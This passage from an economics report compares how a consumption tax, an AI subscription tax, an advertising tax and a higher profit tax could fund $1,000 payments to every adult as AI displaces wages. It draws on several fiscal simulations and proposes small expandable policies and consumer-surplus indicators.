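Today the four taxes would raise about $85 billion, less than a third of the bill. More than four-fifths of that revenue would come from the consumption tax. The flat $10 monthly access charge considered earlier would add $26 per adult. Sanders's fund could in theory cover the whole bill, but only if AI companies paid very large dividends.

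A consumption tax of about 3.9% could fund the whole budget. At that rate, an adult pays $1,000 of tax on roughly $26,000 of taxed purchases, so anyone who spends less than that comes out ahead. The subscription tax would raise too little to matter, though it would also fall mostly on people who can afford it, since CBS News reports that many of the households that pay for AI have high incomes.

### Whether growth could pay instead

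Faster growth would raise revenue without a new tax. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a simulation by the Budget Lab at Yale in which AI raises economic growth to 3.3% a year while workers' share of income falls. As a result, federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher, enough to fund 80% of the $1,000 payments. But the CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit that year, so the payments would compete with many other uses for the money.

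According to extracts in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), the gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. The shift from wages to more lightly taxed profits would therefore cost the government about $216 billion a year in this scenario, two and a half times what the four taxes would raise.

Countries without large AI companies could do worse. Ieong and colleagues simulated six scenarios for Windfall Trust. An average OECD country's revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the worst result was a 28% fall after subtracting fairly modest support for displaced workers. The researchers assume that some gains leave the tax base by going to foreign companies or reaching consumers as lower prices or free services.

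How much of their savings companies pass on to customers can make a large difference to tax revenue. Suppose a worker earns $100, on which the government collects $35. Her employer replaces her with AI that costs $20 from a foreign provider. If the employer keeps the remaining $80 as profit, a 25% profit tax brings in $20. If competition forces it to pass half of the saving on to customers, the tax brings in $10, and if it passes on all of it, the tax brings in nothing. Customers can buy more with what they save, but VAT revenue does not rise because their total spending is unchanged.

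The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) thinks fears of falling tax revenue are exaggerated. It calculates that workers' share of American income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year for revenue to fall, and that growth would restore the revenue a year later unless the share kept dropping. The share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. This is a good argument against predicting an imminent collapse in American revenue, but it is less reassuring about whether revenue will keep up with what governments have to pay for.

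Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modeled government revenue and spending for the 27 EU countries. In their main scenario, automation advances twice as far in private business as in public services, and output grows by 12%. Tax revenue also grows, but more slowly. If health care, education and other services expand as much as people want, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without a larger deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

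If governments instead froze services at their current level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 points. But if the extra capital came from abroad, the deficit would grow even with that freeze, because the capital's owners spend their income in other countries. A government that counts on growth to fund a new cash payment would therefore have to hold back other spending, and a country that imports AI might have no money to spare.

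### Small schemes that can grow

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) ask what the US government should do when nobody knows which of these futures will arrive. They compare four scenarios with the CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
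|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins and many jobs disappear for good | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

AI adds twice as much to productivity growth in the last scenario as in the two before it, yet debt falls by the same amount because the government taxes capital lightly. The economists assume that half of the new capital income comes from investments taxed at about 10%. The other half is subject to the 21% corporate tax and then a 9% tax on shareholders, which together take 28%. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. If the extra income went to both labor and capital and were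 taxed at the richest fifth's average rate of 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points.

The improvement in the first scenario is also less certain than it looks. Of the 39 points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, such as pensions that rise only with prices, and just 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending lag for thirty years. The $1,000 payments would cost about 0.9% of GDP a year. If the government borrowed to make them and raised them in line with GDP, they would add roughly 27 points to the debt-to-GDP ratio over the same period, assuming interest rates matched growth.

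Waiting for clearer evidence would let the government aim its policies better, but the economists warn that data arrive slowly and legislation takes time. By the time American politicians debated the job losses from Chinese imports in the 2000s, much of the damage was already entrenched. If AI enriches a small group of owners, they may also become powerful enough to block a later response.

They suggest starting with small policies that would be useful in several scenarios and that the government could expand quickly. One candidate is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed federal program for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It paid for training and gave workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job half the difference in wages for up to two years. Another is a public fund that begins with modest stock purchases. Congress could also pass automatic triggers that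 start help for workers when unemployment stays above a set level, or start stock purchases when capital's share of income stays above a set level.

Dynan and colleagues do not estimate what this insurance would cost if AI turned out to be harmless, though they think it might not be much. A rough calculation supports them. In their third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any time. If each of them had instead found a job that paid $1,000 a month less than the old one, and the government covered half the difference, the insurance would cost $18 billion a year. That is 7% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 and not much more than the advertising tax would raise. Those still looking for work would need more, but there is a strong case for helping them before sending money to everyone.

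### How competition and lost wages change the ranking

Which tax a government should prepare depends heavily on how much market power AI providers have and how much wage income disappears. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) varies the price of AI and whether displaced workers find new jobs. Individual and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024. If AI companies are monopolists, most of the lost wages become profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI sells at cost, profits shrink as well, and falling prices reduce revenue further.

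A similar test can compare the four taxes. Suppose AI takes over work that earns 10% of American labor income, about $1.7 trillion a year, and the displaced workers find no new jobs. Taxed spending and advertising both fall by a tenth. AI providers keep $1 trillion of the lost wages as profit if they have market power, or $50 billion if competition is strong. If wages do not fall, providers' taxable profit is the $106 billion estimated above with market power, and zero with strong competition. Providers with market power also end free versions, so 44% of the 115 million AI users aged 18 to 64 pay $20 a month. The 44% is the share who would turn down $20 to go without AI, according to the valuation survey's curve.

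| Yearly yield | Competition, wages hold | Market power, wages hold | Competition, wages fall | Market power, wages fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% subscription tax | $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5% advertising tax | $15 billion | $15 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Ten extra points on profits | $0 | $11 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| One point on consumption | $70 billion | $70 billion | $63 billion | $63 billion |

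The consumption tax ranks first in three of the four cases and does slightly worse than the profit tax in the fourth, where the profit tax moves from last place to first. The amounts are only as reliable as the assumptions, but the profit tax ranks first only when market power and lost wages occur together.

A tax can raise a lot of money and still leave the government with less revenue than before. At the average federal tax rate of 20.6%, the government used to collect about $350 billion on the lost wages. The existing 21% tax on $1 trillion of profit replaces $210 billion of that. The government would have to raise the rate to 35% to close the remaining gap of about $140 billion, and to 62% to pay every adult $1,000 as well. Under competition, the gap is about $340 billion, and the government would need a consumption tax of nearly 10% to close it and make the same payments.

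Companies would also respond to such high rates. In a simulated economy, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a digital levy raises about 5% to 25% less once the supply of AI adjusts, and that output settles at 78% of its untaxed level. If the profit tax lost the same share of its revenue, it would raise $75 billion to $95 billion, still more than the consumption tax in the last column. The lost output would be much more serious, and revenue could fall further if companies moved computing abroad.

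The profits might also go to the companies that use AI instead of those that provide it. A special tax on providers would then miss profits that a higher tax on all corporate profits would reach. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues for better taxation of capital income generally for a similar reason. The table also fits Korinek and Lockwood's case for relying mainly on consumption taxes as wages shrink, because owners eventually spend their profits, whichever industry the profits come from.

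### Using surplus estimates without taxing surplus

The triggers Dynan and colleagues propose could miss a gain like the carer's. If competition turns most of AI's benefits into free services, capital's share of income may not rise even as tax revenue falls behind. Estimates of consumer surplus could help a government notice this, as long as nobody's tax bill depends on them.

The simplest use of an estimate is to publish it every year next to GDP and tax revenue. It should give separate figures for willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA), and show how much of the total goes to each income group and how many people receive nothing. A single total would not show that most adults get almost none of it.

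An estimate could also serve as a warning that gains are bypassing the tax base. In the year to July 2026, American users' surplus from AI rose by about $67 billion, nearly ten times the highest estimate of what consumers spend on subscriptions. Officials could review the tax system whenever surplus grows much faster than both household spending on AI and provider profits in two consecutive surveys. The warning should not trigger an automatic tax, because survey results are too uncertain and a large surplus is good for users. A tax on providers would probably raise less than hoped in these conditions, so the review should consider broader taxes.

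Finally, surplus estimates can show how much users lose when a levy drives them away. If a 10% tax adds $2 to a $20 plan, a subscriber who switches to the free version loses at most $2 a month, since the extra features were worth between $20 and $22 to her. If a token tax ended the carer's free version, she could lose $300. A survey of how much each woman valued the service beforehand would show this difference, which a count of canceled subscriptions would miss.

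| Use | Data needed | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly indicator | The same survey each year, with real payments and with people who do not use AI | The total jumps when researchers change the wording or the highest price, or politicians treat it as money they can spend |
| Warning about the tax base | Surplus estimates, household spending on AI, provider profits and tax receipts | A change in who answers the survey sets off the warning, or tax receipts are keeping up with the economy |
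| Test of a levy | AI use and valuations before and after the levy, in places with and without it | Providers change their free versions everywhere at once, so the comparison shows no difference |

American states could run the test by introducing a levy at different times. Detecting a fall from 56% to 54% in the share of adults who use AI would take roughly 10,000 people in each group, or fewer if providers shared their usage records. The government would also have to decide in advance how much loss is acceptable and whether to measure it by WTP or WTA, because officials who chose the measure after seeing the results could make almost any levy pass or fail. For the $10 access charge, users' losses ranged from 18 cents to more than $2 per dollar raised, depending largely on which measure is used.
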